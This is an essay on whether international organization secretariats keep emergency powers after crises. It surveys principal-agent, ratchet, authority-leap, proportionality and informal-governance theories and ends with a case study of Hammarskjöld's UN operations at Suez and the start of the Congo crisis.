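# Whether crises permanently expand the autonomy of international organization secretariats

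## Secretariats, delegated power and how to tell whether it lasted

International organizations such as the United Nations (UN), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Health Organization (WHO) belong to their member states, but a secretariat runs each of them from day to day. It consists of a permanent staff and an executive head (a Secretary-General, a Managing Director, a Director-General). In a crisis the executive head often receives or takes extra room to act, because a decision by a hundred or more governments would come too late. Scholars disagree about whether secretariats keep that room afterwards, and known cases have ended differently. During the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a new and sometimes fatal pneumonia, the WHO's leadership issued travel warnings without any legal power to do so, and in 2005 the member states wrote emergency powers for the Director-General into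 binding rules (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019, *International authority and the emergency problematique*). The IMF added an exemption to its lending rules in May 2010 so that it could lend to Greece, and removed it in January 2016.

### Assembly, board and secretariat

States create an international organization by treaty, and the treaty divides the work among several bodies. Every member state has a seat in the assembly, which meets rarely, often once a year. A smaller board or council meets far more often and makes decisions between assembly meetings. The secretariat gathers information, drafts proposals and carries out the other two bodies' decisions. *Means of Bureaucratic Influence* describes secretariats as the international counterparts of national and local administrations.

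| Organization | All members | Smaller body | Executive head | Who appoints the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | General Assembly | Security Council | Secretary-General | General Assembly, on the Security Council's recommendation |
| IMF | Board of Governors | Executive Board | Managing Director | Executive Board |
| WHO | World Health Assembly | Executive Board | Director-General | Health Assembly, on the Executive Board's nomination |

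The UN fits the pattern loosely, because the Security Council deals with war and peace and does not supervise the staff as a board would.

Governments control the staff through these upper bodies, as Bradley and Kelley (2008) point out in *The Concept of International Delegation*, so some have more control than others. At the World Bank, the United States has strong means of control and some other members have weak ones. *Multilateral Development Banks as Agents of Connectivity* calls it a paradox that states create the organization to act for them but are also part of it, because they sit in its assembly. It therefore matters whether emergency powers went to the states on the board or to the staff beneath them.

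### Why states delegate, and what they keep

Political scientists usually describe this arrangement in terms borrowed from economics. The member states together are the principal, which delegates a task, and the secretariat is the agent, which carries it out. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal must be able to revoke. Agency slack is independent action by the agent that the principal does not want. It can take the form of shirking, when staff put in less effort than they should, or slippage, when they bend policy towards their own preferences.

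States run this risk because a standing staff is useful. It builds up knowledge that no single government has, such as the WHO's knowledge of how influenza strains spread. A monitoring body makes states' promises more believable, because a state that cheats can expect to be exposed. Bradley and Kelley also point out that a staff can fill gaps in treaties that governments would otherwise have to negotiate each time. This is probably most useful in an emergency, which no treaty foresees in detail and which leaves little time to negotiate.

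Members that delegate power to a secretariat spend time and money supervising it, even when it is loyal. Disloyal officials may not be the main danger, however. In *Beyond institutional design*, Lall (2017) uses the first quantitative data set on the performance of international organizations to argue that states do more harm than officials, because they use the organizations for narrow national ends. A secretariat that keeps extra autonomy after a crisis therefore does not necessarily harm its members.

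Members can keep control in several ways. The executive head usually serves a five-year term and needs their votes for another. In November 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other fourteen members of the Security Council supported him. More states can use money as leverage. The United States refused to pay its UN dues in the 1990s until the organization reformed, and Bradley and Kelley note that even small states can protest effectively by withholding funds. Governments also choose whether to send the troops that peacekeeping missions depend on.

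The board learns what the staff are doing from required reports, but the staff write those reports and generally know more than the board. Staffing rules vary a good deal. Heldt and Schmidtke (2017), in *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations*, compared six organizations and found that the IMF and the WHO have recruited without explicit approval from their members since their foundation, while the World Bank's main lending arms recruit under the direction of their executive board. Members can also rewrite the mandate. A precise mandate leaves less discretion than a vague one, and the Security Council has so much discretion partly because it can use its powers whenever it finds a "threat to the peace".

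### Authority, discretion, autonomy and capabilities

When people say that a crisis made an organization more powerful, they may mean any of four changes, which need not occur together.

Authority is the organization's recognized right to decide for its members or direct them, even when some of them object. Kreuder-Sonnen distinguishes this from autonomy, and one of his own cases illustrates the difference. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which obliged every state to criminalize support for terrorists and freeze their funds, whether or not the state had joined the existing treaty on the subject. The Council had never before legislated for the whole world in this way. But the United States had drafted most of the text, and the new authority went to the states on the Council, not to the Secretary-General.

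Discretion is the range of decisions an agent may make without asking first. Principals grant it deliberately, by setting a goal and leaving the means open. Autonomy is the secretariat's ability to form its own judgment and act on it, even against the wishes of some members. More discretion often brings more autonomy, but not always. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, who could choose which sites to visit and how to collect evidence but had little autonomy because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results.

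A secretariat's autonomy depends not only on outside pressure but also on whether it has judgment of its own to defend. In *Under what conditions does bureaucracy matter*, Ege, Bauer and colleagues (2022) distinguish autonomy of will, the capacity to form independent preferences, from autonomy of action, the formal powers and resources to pursue them. They traced 17 decisions at four UN agencies, including the WHO. Autonomy of action appeared to make no difference where autonomy of will was missing. When a decision was both technically complex and politically contested, even secretariats that lacked autonomy could influence it. Many crisis decisions are both, so a secretariat getting its way in an emergency is poor evidence that it has become more autonomous.

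Capabilities are money and staff. Ege and colleagues treat them as part of autonomy of action, whereas Heldt and Schmidtke measure them separately. Their figures suggest they are right to, since an executive head can have a wide legal remit and still depend on donors for the means to use it. The WHO's permanent staff shrank during the 2000s, as the Director-General gained new legal powers. By 2015 the organization drew almost 80 percent of its income from external sources such as the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation.

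A hypothetical case shows how far the four can diverge. Suppose sixty states share several rivers and run a Flood Organization. Its board can only recommend that a state open its dams. Its director decides alone when to publish a flood forecast, and does so even when an upstream government objects. After a flood kills thousands of people, the members amend the treaty so that the board can order any state to release or hold back water, and they double the budget. They also require the director to clear every forecast with the board, and they staff the forecasting office with officials on loan from the five largest contributors.

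The flood strengthened the Flood Organization, which now has more authority and more money. But its director has less discretion, because publication needs permission, and its secretariat has less autonomy, because the forecasters' careers depend on governments that may want a forecast softened.

### Granted and seized discretion

An executive head exercises granted discretion when using emergency powers that members conferred before the emergency, in a treaty, a regulation or a resolution. The head seizes discretion by acting without prior authorization and defending the step as necessary. Kreuder-Sonnen expects the emergency powers of international organizations to rest mostly on such extra-legal steps, because few organizations have anything like the emergency clauses in almost all national constitutions. The Security Council, with its powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, is one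 of the exceptions.

Principals may welcome the discretion an organization seizes. In 2010 the European Central Bank began to buy the bonds of euro-area governments in financial trouble. According to Kreuder-Sonnen, the European Union's treaties had denied the bank the role of lender of last resort to states, yet most euro-area governments, including Germany's, supported its interventions behind the scenes. The purchases are therefore a poor example of agency slack, which by definition is action the principal does not want. Lawyers can also disagree about whether an organization has seized discretion at all. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that the bank's follow-up plan of 2012 lay within its mandate. It is safest to classify a step by what the rules and the members had authorized when it was taken, noting any dispute about that and disregarding later approval.

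What counts as persistence depends on whether the head of the secretariat was granted a power or seized it. Because a granted power existed before the crisis, its survival alone is not evidence of change. Change would show if the head now uses the power more readily or for smaller emergencies, or if members have widened or narrowed it. If the head seized the power, its survival in any form is a change.

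### Before, during and after

To find out whether emergency discretion lasted, one needs to list which decisions the executive head could make alone and which needed the consent of the board or the state concerned. There should be separate lists for shortly before the crisis, its height, and about one, five and ten years after it. They should cover practice as well as rules, since Heldt and Schmidtke show that organizations can also gain power informally, when members and officials begin to interpret an old mandate in a new way.

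The late dates are included because new powers can take years to be withdrawn or limited. The IMF's exemption of 2010 was still in force after one year and after five, but was gone before the tenth. After the 2001 attacks, the Security Council imposed sanctions on individual terrorism suspects and gave them no legal remedy. An observer in 2002 would have recorded a new power and no effective resistance. The EU's Court of Justice first struck down European measures implementing the sanctions in 2008, and the Security Council then accepted limits step by step, as Kreuder-Sonnen describes in E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*.

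At each later date, the outcome falls into one of five classes:

- Lapsed: the power ran out or fell into disuse, and nobody took a decision against it.
- Rolled back: members or a court reversed or restricted it, or critics forced the organization to do so.
- Renewed as temporary: members extended it but set a new end date.
- Codified with limits: members wrote it into the permanent rules and attached new conditions, such as a duty to consult a committee.
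- Codified in full: members wrote it into the permanent rules much as the head had used it.

Scholars call a lasting gain a ratchet. Rollback and codification with limits are the hardest outcomes to tell apart, because both leave the head with less power than at the height of the crisis. If the permanent rules now let the head do something they did not allow before the crisis, members have codified the power, even if they attached conditions. Some powers also survive through repeated use alone. The Security Council legislated for all states again in 2004, 2014 and 2017 without any amendment of the UN Charter. Such a power has not lapsed, but nobody has codified it either, so it is better to record it as a practice than to force it into one of these classes.

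If a principal can by definition revoke what it delegates, no delegated power is strictly permanent. Bradley and Kelley treat permanence as a matter of degree, which depends on how long a grant runs, how hard it is to renegotiate and how hard it is for a state to leave. In practice, a power has become permanent when it continues unless somebody acts and those who object lack the votes to end it. At the IMF, a rule is far harder to remove from the founding treaty than from an ordinary lending policy. The Executive Board can change such a policy by a majority of the votes cast, but amending the treaty takes three-fifths of the members with 85 percent of the voting power. The United States alone holds more than 15 percent, so it can block any amendment.

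A before-and-after comparison can still mislead if the organization was already growing. The IMF started with 100 permanent staff and had 2,611 by 2015, and the staff of the European institutions grew almost linearly for six decades. Almost any crisis during such growth will seem to have enlarged the organization. The comparison should therefore start several years before the crisis, early enough to show the trend, and include reforms that members were already negotiating. For example, governments had been discussing new international health rules for years, without much progress, when SARS broke out.

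New formal powers are better evidence than new staff because they are rarer. Heldt and Schmidtke cite a study of 72 organizations by Lenz and colleagues, which found that the number of delegated tasks barely changed at many of them between 1975 and 2010. If an executive head gains a new legal power within two years of an emergency, steady background growth is therefore an unlikely explanation. It is much more likely that the emergency created an opportunity to adopt a reform already in preparation, and only the negotiating history can show how far that reform had progressed beforehand.

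## Why emergency discretion might persist, lapse or be taken back

The idea that emergency powers outlast emergencies comes from the study of national governments. Scholars of international organizations have since asked whether it also holds for organizations that have no police, raise no taxes and depend on their members' goodwill. Their answers differ mainly because they disagree about who gains from a crisis. Some think the staff gain, others think the most powerful members do, and others think it is whichever side makes the better public case for or against the emergency measures.

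### The ratchet in national governments

Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, gave the argument its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of government in the United States. In a war or a depression, citizens demand action and officials respond by taking new powers. When the crisis ends, the government gives up only some of these powers, so it ends up larger than it would have been without the crisis. Higgs looked at the scope of the government's authority as well as its spending, because a price or wage control can matter a great deal and cost little. He also thought crises change opinion, since people who have lived with a control for some years stop finding it strange. For example, Congress introduced the withholding of income tax from wages in 1943 to help pay for the war and kept it afterwards.

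Legal scholars make a similar argument about civil liberties. Oren Gross and Fionnuala Ní Aoláin wrote in *Law in Times of Crisis* (2006) that officials "grow accustomed to the convenience of emergency powers" and are unlikely to give them up. Kreuder-Sonnen quotes them and takes further reasons why such powers persist from the same literature. The executive often holds the information, such as secret intelligence, that would show whether the danger has passed. Courts hesitate to strike down a measure that may be essential, and a court that upholds one makes it harder to reverse. New agencies defend their own existence, and the need for a majority to change the law also protects them.

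None of these mechanisms depends on whether the emergency measures worked. If the domestic theory is right, some of the extra power should therefore survive even a badly handled crisis, which makes the theory fairly easy to test.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, rejected the theory in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), complaining that its supporters rarely explain why the movement should go in only one direction. Citizens and judges can get used to restored liberties just as officials can get used to new powers, and American governments have dropped many wartime restrictions once the war was over. The objection is serious, because a list of surviving emergency powers proves little without a count of those that disappeared. Kreuder-Sonnen himself describes a struggle in which those who gained from the emergency push to keep the powers and those who lost push to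 end them, and he thinks only that the first group starts with an advantage.

### Staff with aims of their own

In principal-agent theory, what happens to emergency discretion depends on how well the members can control their staff. Hawkins and colleagues argue that officials have aims of their own, which they can pursue where the mandate is ambiguous and the members either lack the means to stop them or cannot agree to use those means. Uncertainty helps the staff because members who see a bad result often cannot tell whether the staff or outside events caused it. A crisis brings more ambiguity and uncertainty than usual, which gives officials more opportunities to pursue their own aims.

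Not every staff will use such an opportunity. In *Autonomy and international organisations*, Cortell and Peterson (2021) use a combination of staffing rules, crises and institutional design to explain why some do.

Staffing rules shape what officials want. Officials whom the organization recruits itself, and who share a profession, tend to develop a common view of what their job demands, while officials on loan from governments are less likely to. The WHO's staff are largely doctors and other public health experts. Asked where the WHO got its mandate to act as it did over SARS, J. W. Lee, who became Director-General in 2003, replied that in a sense its mandate was the truth. But professional staff also want their organization to survive, which can make them cautious. When the Palestine Liberation Organization applied to join the WHO in 1989, the United States threatened to withhold its contribution,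 about a quarter of the budget. Hiroshi Nakajima, then Director-General, lobbied members to put the agency's health before politics and brokered a compromise.

Officials press for change during crises because a crisis gives them an occasion to seek what they already wanted. Whether they succeed depends on the organization's design. Cortell and Peterson compare several designs in *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, an early draft of the theory. If the staff must ask before acting and the members need broad agreement to approve, little will change. Staff who may act first can alter the organization's practice on their own if the members need broad agreement to stop them. Where a few members control the decision, they can easily reverse what the staff do, but they are few enough to persuade, so the staff's best course is to propose changes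 and win those members over.

A demanding voting rule makes an action already taken harder to reverse. Suppose the Flood Organization has a board of ten members with one vote each, and its director publishes a list of dams that may fail without asking the board first. Three members welcome the list and seven want it withdrawn. If overruling the director takes six votes, the seven opponents win. If it takes eight, they fall one short and the list stays up, although most of the board opposes it. Under a rule of unanimity, a single supporter could protect it.

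Three supporters would not have been enough under any of these rules if the director had asked for permission first. In general, if a board of *n* members needs *q* votes for any decision, a director needs *q* supporters to get permission in advance but only *n* − *q* + 1 to avoid being overruled after acting, because the remaining *q* − 1 members are too few to overrule.

| Votes needed for a decision | Supporters needed if the director asks first | Supporters needed if the director acts first |
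|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 of 10 | 8 | 3 |
| 10 of 10 | 10 | 1 |

The harder it is for members to reach a decision, the more a director gains by acting first. An expiry date removes this advantage. If the director's power to publish ends after a year unless the board renews it, three supporters are no longer enough to keep it, because renewal takes six, eight or ten votes, depending on the voting rule.

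Officials face restraints other than votes, however, as the World Trade Organization (WTO) found in a dispute about its own court. The Appellate Body, a panel of seven that heard appeals in trade disputes, ruled that it could accept written arguments from non-governmental organizations. Governments had considered such a rule when they negotiated the treaty, and most had opposed it. A large majority of members objected to the ruling, but some, including the United States, supported outside participation. Because a ruling stood unless all members agreed to reject it, the objectors could not overturn this one.

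In November 2000 the Appellate Body went further and published a procedure for submitting such arguments in a case about asbestos. WTO members held a special meeting, at which the chair told the judges to exercise "extreme caution" in future. The judges then rejected all 17 submissions that had followed the procedure. The voting rule had protected their claim that they could accept such submissions, but the protests stopped them from doing so. Consensus rules could also work against the judges, because they allowed the United States to block the appointment of new ones. In December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few judges left to hear appeals.

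Officials may also decide not to repeat a step that nobody punished. In 1970 the WHO's Director-General, Marcolino Candau, announced an outbreak of cholera in Guinea after the government had refused to report it. He had the Executive Board's approval but admitted that he was acting outside the health regulations. There was little protest, yet the staff went back to being cautious and did not exceed the regulations in this way again before SARS. This fits the judgment in *Dutiful agents, rogue actors, or both* (Cortell and Peterson 2006) that even staff who are able to depart from their members' wishes usually do what their members intend.

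Cortell and Peterson's theory predicts that a seized power will last if the staff wanted it before the crisis, could use it without permission and face opponents who lack the votes to end it. The theory is better at explaining whether staff can act than whether they will. Cortell and Peterson concede that they cannot predict whether professional duty or dependence on the members will have more influence on staff.

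SARS is also an awkward case for their theory of how staff escape members' control, because the membership approved of what the staff did. In their early draft, they count an action as autonomous only if it runs counter to the intentions of the membership as a whole and the members cannot overturn it. China and Canada did complain about the travel warnings, but by the end of May 2003 the World Health Assembly had unanimously asked the Director-General to issue alerts about similar threats in future.

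A lack of open conflict is hard to interpret. Mark Pollack, a political scientist whom Cortell and Peterson quote, pointed out that effective control produces few punishments because officials foresee them and adjust. A secretariat head who is never reprimanded after a crisis may therefore be very independent or very obedient. To tell which, researchers need to find decisions on which the head and the leading member states wanted different things.

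### Authority leaps

Kreuder-Sonnen starts from the members' approval. He argues that research on slack and research on the culture of bureaucracies both deal with mission creep, in which an organization takes on tasks that nobody gave it, slowly and in ways that are hard to see. In the first, staff take small steps because members would notice and stop large ones. In the second, which draws most on Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore's *Rules for the World* (2004), officials come to define problems in ways that call for more work by their own organization.

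Emergency measures are sudden and public, and often have to be. The European Central Bank could calm the markets in 2010 and 2012 only if investors knew what it was doing. Kreuder-Sonnen calls such a step an authority leap and considers it different in kind from mission creep. In an authority leap, an organization takes over other bodies' functions, overrides rights of the states or people under its authority, and defends both as necessary. When the WHO issued its travel warnings, for example, it bypassed the assembly that would normally have granted such a power and overrode the governments of the places concerned.

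An authority leap may benefit the states on a council and not the secretariat, as Resolution 1373 showed. Powerful states may also use a secretariat to carry out their decisions. A leap shows that the staff are autonomous only when they judge the emergency and choose the response themselves. Of the three cases Kreuder-Sonnen examines at length in his 2019 article, this is true only of the WHO.

He expects authority leaps to last because of how they begin. An international organization cannot force its members to obey, so it can take emergency powers only if its most powerful members want or at least tolerate this. Those members usually share in the new authority and bear little of its burden, so they have a reason to keep it, or at least no reason to oppose it. They also have the votes and influence to protect it. Unanimity and supermajority rules help them, as the example of the dams illustrates.

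Law also helps secretariats keep their emergency discretion. International rules can change through practice, so if most states accept a breach as an improvement, it may become the new reading of the rule and a precedent for the next emergency. Courts are weak and have reason to defer to political pressure. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the euro area's permanent rescue fund during the crisis. Yet the same court ruled against the terrorism sanctions in 2008, seven years after the attacks on the United States. Judges may defer during an emergency and become bolder once it has faded.

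Kreuder-Sonnen says his article cannot settle under what conditions the ratchet occurs and aims only to show that it can occur in very different organizations. He selected three cases in which an organization took emergency powers, and in all three the powers lasted or seemed likely to. The cases are good evidence that emergency powers can persist, but they cannot support his broader claim that such powers tend to become permanent, because nobody can estimate a tendency from three examples chosen to illustrate a phenomenon. He also leaves open why many cross-border crises led to no emergency powers.

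### Whether the powers can be defended

Kreuder-Sonnen's book from the same year, *Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, tries to explain why some powers last and others do not. Its six cases, two each from the Security Council, the EU and the WHO, include rollbacks. The theory begins from the fact that an international organization has authority only as long as others recognize it. After an emergency, those who gained from the new powers and those who lost argue about whether to keep them. If the opponents convince enough of the members and the public, the organization has to make concessions or risk its standing.

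Defenders and opponents disagree about whether the powers were proportionate, a standard Kreuder-Sonnen takes from the ethics of war and of states of emergency. Defenders say the measures were necessary and worked, while opponents say they were useless or unnecessary and did too much harm. In his summary for E-International Relations, he puts less weight on the speakers' rank or skill than on how well their claims fit the circumstances. Claims of necessity convince people while they still feel threatened, and claims of success need visible results. Complaints about harm are most persuasive when the measures interfere with widely recognized individual rights, since restrictions on governments are easier to defend.

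Suppose the Flood Organization's director gains the power to order evacuations. Members will find it hard to oppose this power if a dam breaks after the residents have left, but they will struggle to defend it if the water never rises and farmers lose a harvest. The director may have judged the risk equally well both times. A precaution that works can also look unnecessary afterwards, because people never see the disaster it prevented. For this theory, "success" therefore has to mean what members and the public believed the measures achieved, which may differ from what the measures did achieve.

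The Security Council is the best evidence that the balance of power does not decide every outcome. The United States and most of the other permanent members wanted to keep both the Council's new power to legislate and its sanctions on individuals, but the Council had to accept limits on the sanctions. The WHO's emergency powers also fared differently after SARS and after the mild influenza pandemic of 2009, although the organization was the same. Kreuder-Sonnen concludes that his theory explains the six cases exceptionally well. To explain the euro area's bailouts, however, he has to rely on both the force of the arguments and the institutional power of those who made them.

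Vabulas (2020), reviewing the book in *Christian Kreuder-Sonnen. 2019. Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, asks whether a ratchet may simply be a reform. If the old procedures failed in an emergency and the members replaced them, they may have wanted a stronger organization all along. She also wonders how often anyone wins such an argument without the support of powerful states, and whether the theory amounts to saying that small changes last and large ones do not. The sanctions case partly answers her question about power. Her question about reform applies to every theory of the ratchet and is harder to answer without the negotiating history of each change.

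Opponents may also stop objecting without being convinced. In a short essay in *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021), Monika Heupel examines Resolution 1540 of 2004, in which the Security Council required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. The committee in charge put states in touch with established organizations that could help them. It asked states for reports like those they already wrote for other UN bodies, and it did not punish states that failed to comply. This gave critics little reason to go on objecting. Heupel also warns that states that accept one such resolution have not necessarily accepted that the Council has a general power to legislate.

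Markus Patberg, another contributor, points out that undoing the EU's crisis institutions would usually require a treaty change, which every member must approve. Under such strict rules, opponents may persuade nearly everyone and still fail. The proportionality theory should therefore work best for powers that members can limit by an ordinary decision, or that the head of an organization can give up alone.

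The theory also risks circular reasoning. It explains nothing if the only evidence that a power was defensible is that it survived. Researchers therefore have to use evidence from before the members' decision when they judge how severe the crisis seemed, how well the measures appeared to work and whose rights they affected.

### When powerful states take control

Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, gives a reason to expect the reverse of a ratchet. An organization's strongest members can usually get what they want by acting alone or through another body, which would hurt the other members. The strongest members therefore cannot credibly promise to follow a rule that would badly damage their interests, while weaker members can because they have fewer alternatives. Stone infers an unwritten bargain in which weaker members ordinarily have a larger share of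 the formal votes than their resources would justify, and a powerful member takes temporary control when its stakes are high.

That member can lobby the executive head, shape the agenda or rely on other governments to give way on matters they care less about, all without changing the rules. Stone calls this informal governance, meaning unwritten rules and shared expectations that modify or replace the formal ones. Informal governance is easiest where the executive head has wide discretion. A head who decides in private can accommodate a powerful member without explaining why, whereas judges have to give legal reasons for their decisions, so open pressure on them looks improper. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Stone describes the IMF's strong management and weak Executive Board as a back channel through which the United States can control the organization.

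Emergency powers can increase an executive head's discretion while reducing the secretariat's autonomy. A Managing Director who can approve a loan overnight has more discretion than one who must wait for the board. But if the US Treasury decides which loans are urgent, the staff have less influence than they would under the slower procedure.

Stone expects such control to be temporary. If a leading state interfered all the time, weaker members would gain too little from the organization to stay, so the leading state has an interest in restraint. The formal rules should apply again once its interests are no longer at stake. The head's discretion may well survive, because it allows the leading state to intervene through the head again in the next crisis. For the IMF, the theory implies that exceptions to lending rules should appear when the United States presses for them, when the borrower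 is important and when it urgently needs money. Stone tests this on the IMF's own records.

His critics give the staff more weight. Jeffrey Chwieroth, whose research Stone summarizes, found that countries received larger IMF loans if their top economic officials had trained in British and American economics departments, as many IMF staff had. Countries close to the United States also received larger loans. Stone suggests that the staff may have the most influence over small countries in normal times, and the United States over important countries when its interests are strongly at stake, but Chwieroth's data could not show whether this was so. If it is, secretariats are most likely to act independently in emergencies that no great power cares much about.

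Mareike Kleine raised a different difficulty when she found that governments making EU law gave way to one another on sensitive matters, regardless of wealth or size. Stone replies that most of the governments involved had little at stake in these cases. That may be true, but one could dismiss almost any evidence against the theory in the same way. To test it fairly, researchers have to establish how much a crisis mattered to the leading state, from its loans, trade or alliances, before they look at how the organization behaved.

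Formal rules can also reduce informal influence. In the 1980s, developing countries with a seat on the World Bank's Executive Board received more than their share from its fund for poor countries. Kevin Morrison found that this advantage disappeared after the bank began to tie the money to its staff's ratings of each country's performance. Staff had helped develop the ratings, although the United States and other donors used their own informal influence to get the new system adopted. The staff gained without an emergency, through a routine reform that powerful members wanted.

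### Telling the theories apart

Failed interventions test the theories better than successful ones, because most of the theories allow some of the power to survive a success. A failure here is a case in which an organization used emergency powers and did harm, or turned out not to have needed them. Doing too little does not count as failure in this sense, and members may respond to it by giving the organization more power. After a failure, the domestic ratchet predicts that part of the power will remain, and Kreuder-Sonnen's first account predicts the same as long as the leading members support it. His proportionality theory predicts rollback or new limits.

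Interventions driven by a powerful state make it possible to distinguish growth in the organization's authority from growth in the secretariat's autonomy. Few of the scholars discussed here made predictions for all three situations, so some entries in the table are inferences from the mechanisms they describe.

| Theory | After a successful intervention | After a failed intervention | After an intervention driven by a powerful state |
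|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic ratchet | The head gives up some powers and keeps others | The same, because habit and inertia do not depend on results | The same, whoever started it |
| Principal-agent theory (staffing, crises and voting rules) | The power lasts if the staff already wanted it and opponents lack the votes to end it | The power may survive on paper for the same reason, but protests may stop the staff from using it | Staff autonomy grows little, because the controlling members can reverse what the staff do |
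| Authority leaps | Members accept the action as a precedent and often codify it | The power lasts if the leading members still support it | The organization's authority grows, but the powerful state directs its use |
| Proportionality theory | Members codify the power or let the practice continue, unless it seriously harmed individual rights | Members roll the power back or attach new limits | The power lasts only if its supporters can defend it, even against well-placed opponents |
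| Informal governance | The head's discretion lasts if it is useful to the leading states | Complaints lead to tighter rules only if the leading states accept them | Staff autonomy falls during the crisis, and the ordinary rules return afterwards |

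## The United Nations after Hungary, Suez and the Congo, 1956 to 1973

Dag Hammarskjöld, the Swedish civil servant who was UN Secretary-General from 1953 until his death in 1961, ran two emergency military operations that the UN Charter did not provide for. Most governments thought the first, at Suez in 1956, had gone well. The second, in the Congo from 1960, divided them so badly that the Soviet Union tried to abolish his post. Because the same man used similar powers in both operations, comparing them helps show whether emergency powers survive only when members approve of the results.

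Before 1956 a Secretary-General had a staff, the right under Article 99 of the Charter to bring a threat to peace before the Security Council, and whatever tasks the members gave him. UN military observers had watched over truces in the Middle East since 1948, but no Secretary-General had directed a force of armed units, and in the Korean War the UN had left command to the United States. Hammarskjöld's standing was already rising. In January 1955 he flew to Beijing to negotiate for captured American airmen, claiming authority from the Charter rather than from an Assembly resolution that had condemned China. China released the airmen over the following months.

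### Suez, 1956

Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October 1956, and Britain and France soon joined the attack to regain control of the Suez Canal. British and French vetoes blocked the Security Council, so the General Assembly met in emergency session under a procedure it had created in 1950 for such deadlocks. UN Peacekeeping's official history gives most of the credit for the UN force that followed to Hammarskjöld and Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister.

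The UN General Assembly's *Resolutions adopted without reference to a Committee* (1956) show that the Assembly gave Hammarskjöld his authority in stages. On 4 November it gave him 48 hours to submit a plan for a force, to which the nations concerned would have to consent. He submitted the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the plan* (1956) the same day. On 5 November the Assembly created a UN command and put E. L. M. Burns, the Canadian general who led the observers, in charge of it. On 7 November it approved the rest of the plan and authorized Hammarskjöld to write regulations for the force and to take "all other necessary administrative and executive action". The first officers reached Egypt on 12 November and the first troops on 15 November.

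The request for a plan for the force passed by 57 votes to none, with 19 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Question considered by the Security Council at its 749th and 750th meetings* (1956). The Assembly's record for 7 November shows that the final mandate passed by 64 votes to none, with 12 members abstaining, including the Soviet Union and its allies. The members therefore granted Hammarskjöld his discretion at Suez before he used it, though they did so in the middle of the emergency.

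The Assembly had settled the force's purpose and commander and left most other decisions to Hammarskjöld, who described them in the United Nations' *Summary study of the experience derived from the establishment and operation* (1958). Twenty-four governments offered troops, and he took contingents from ten, none of them a permanent member of the Security Council. Egypt had considerable influence. When it objected to Canadian infantry, who looked and sounded too British, Canada sent support units instead. In February 1957 Hammarskjöld concluded an agreement with Egypt on the legal status of the troops. He reported it to the Assembly the same day, and the members noted it with approval two weeks later. His staff also bought vehicles from the departing British army and gave the soldiers light blue helmet liners so that people could recognize them.

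Hammarskjöld's independence is harder to judge. He worked against the aims of two permanent members, Britain and France, but the United States was on his side and refused to support the pound while British troops stayed in Egypt. Britain and France had said they would stop fighting once Egypt and Israel accepted a UN force. Hammarskjöld gave them the assurance they needed to retreat with dignity, but American financial pressure probably did more to make them leave.

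Hammarskjöld chaired an advisory committee of seven governments. They could ask for a new meeting of the Assembly if something urgent arose, but had never done so by October 1958. The committee did not vote. Members who disagreed put their views on the record, and Hammarskjöld decided. He also had considerable control over what governments outside the committee learned. At a confidential session, recorded in the United Nations' *Meeting of the Advisory Committee on UNEF* (1957), he told the committee that his coming report to the Assembly was as complete as possible but "playing down the political problem".

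### The principles of 1958

In August 1958 President Eisenhower called for a standby UN peace force. Hammarskjöld advised against a standing force in his study two months later, because crises differed too much. Troops in Lebanon, where the UN had sent observers that summer, would soon have become a party to the civil conflict. Jordan's government thought a foreign force hard to reconcile with its sovereignty. Arrangements made for another Suez would have been useless in either country. He asked the Assembly to endorse a set of principles instead:

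- The UN needs the consent of the host government to station troops and of the contributing governments to use them.
- Permanent members of the Security Council, and countries with a special interest in the conflict, supply no units.
- Soldiers never fire first, but they may defend themselves and the positions they have orders to hold.
- The force takes no part in internal conflicts and does not impose a political solution.
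- All members share the extra costs according to the normal scale of contributions.
- The Secretary-General directs the operation, and an advisory committee may advise but not overrule him.

Hammarskjöld also set out limits on his own office in writing. Only the Assembly or the Security Council could decide to launch an operation, and neither could properly delegate that decision to the Secretary-General in general terms. Within an operation, he had only the authority delegated to him. But someone had to interpret the terms of the delegation, and he acknowledged that they could be incomplete or very broad. He noted that the Assembly's decision on Jordan would have allowed him to organize almost any kind of operation short of military coercion.

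Adopting the principles would have codified much of what he had improvised at Suez. The Soviet Union and its allies were wary from the start. According to committee minutes in the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Emergency Force* (1958), the Soviet delegate wanted to debate the study together with the routine progress report on the force. Norway's delegate replied that the study raised wider and more complex questions about the future. The committee voted 31 to 9, with 18 abstentions, to consider the two separately. The Assembly supported the existing force but never formally adopted the principles.

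By then Hammarskjöld had shown that he would sometimes act without a decision. On his reappointment in September 1957, he had told the Assembly that a Secretary-General should act without guidance if necessary to fill a "vacuum" in the existing system. When the Soviet Union vetoed a proposal to strengthen the observer group in Lebanon in July 1958, he told the Security Council that he would enlarge the group anyway, and nobody stopped him. This was seized discretion on a small scale. One veto had been enough to deny him permission, but ordering him to stop would have required a majority and the agreement of all the permanent members.

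### The Congo, 1960 to 1961

The Congo became independent of Belgium on 30 June 1960. Within two weeks its army had mutinied, Belgium had sent in troops, and the mining province of Katanga had declared its secession. President Joseph Kasavubu and Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba cabled Hammarskjöld for military help. On 13 July Hammarskjöld called an urgent meeting of the Security Council under Article 99, the first time a Secretary-General had clearly used that power. The article let him put the crisis on the agenda, but he still needed the Council's authority to send soldiers.

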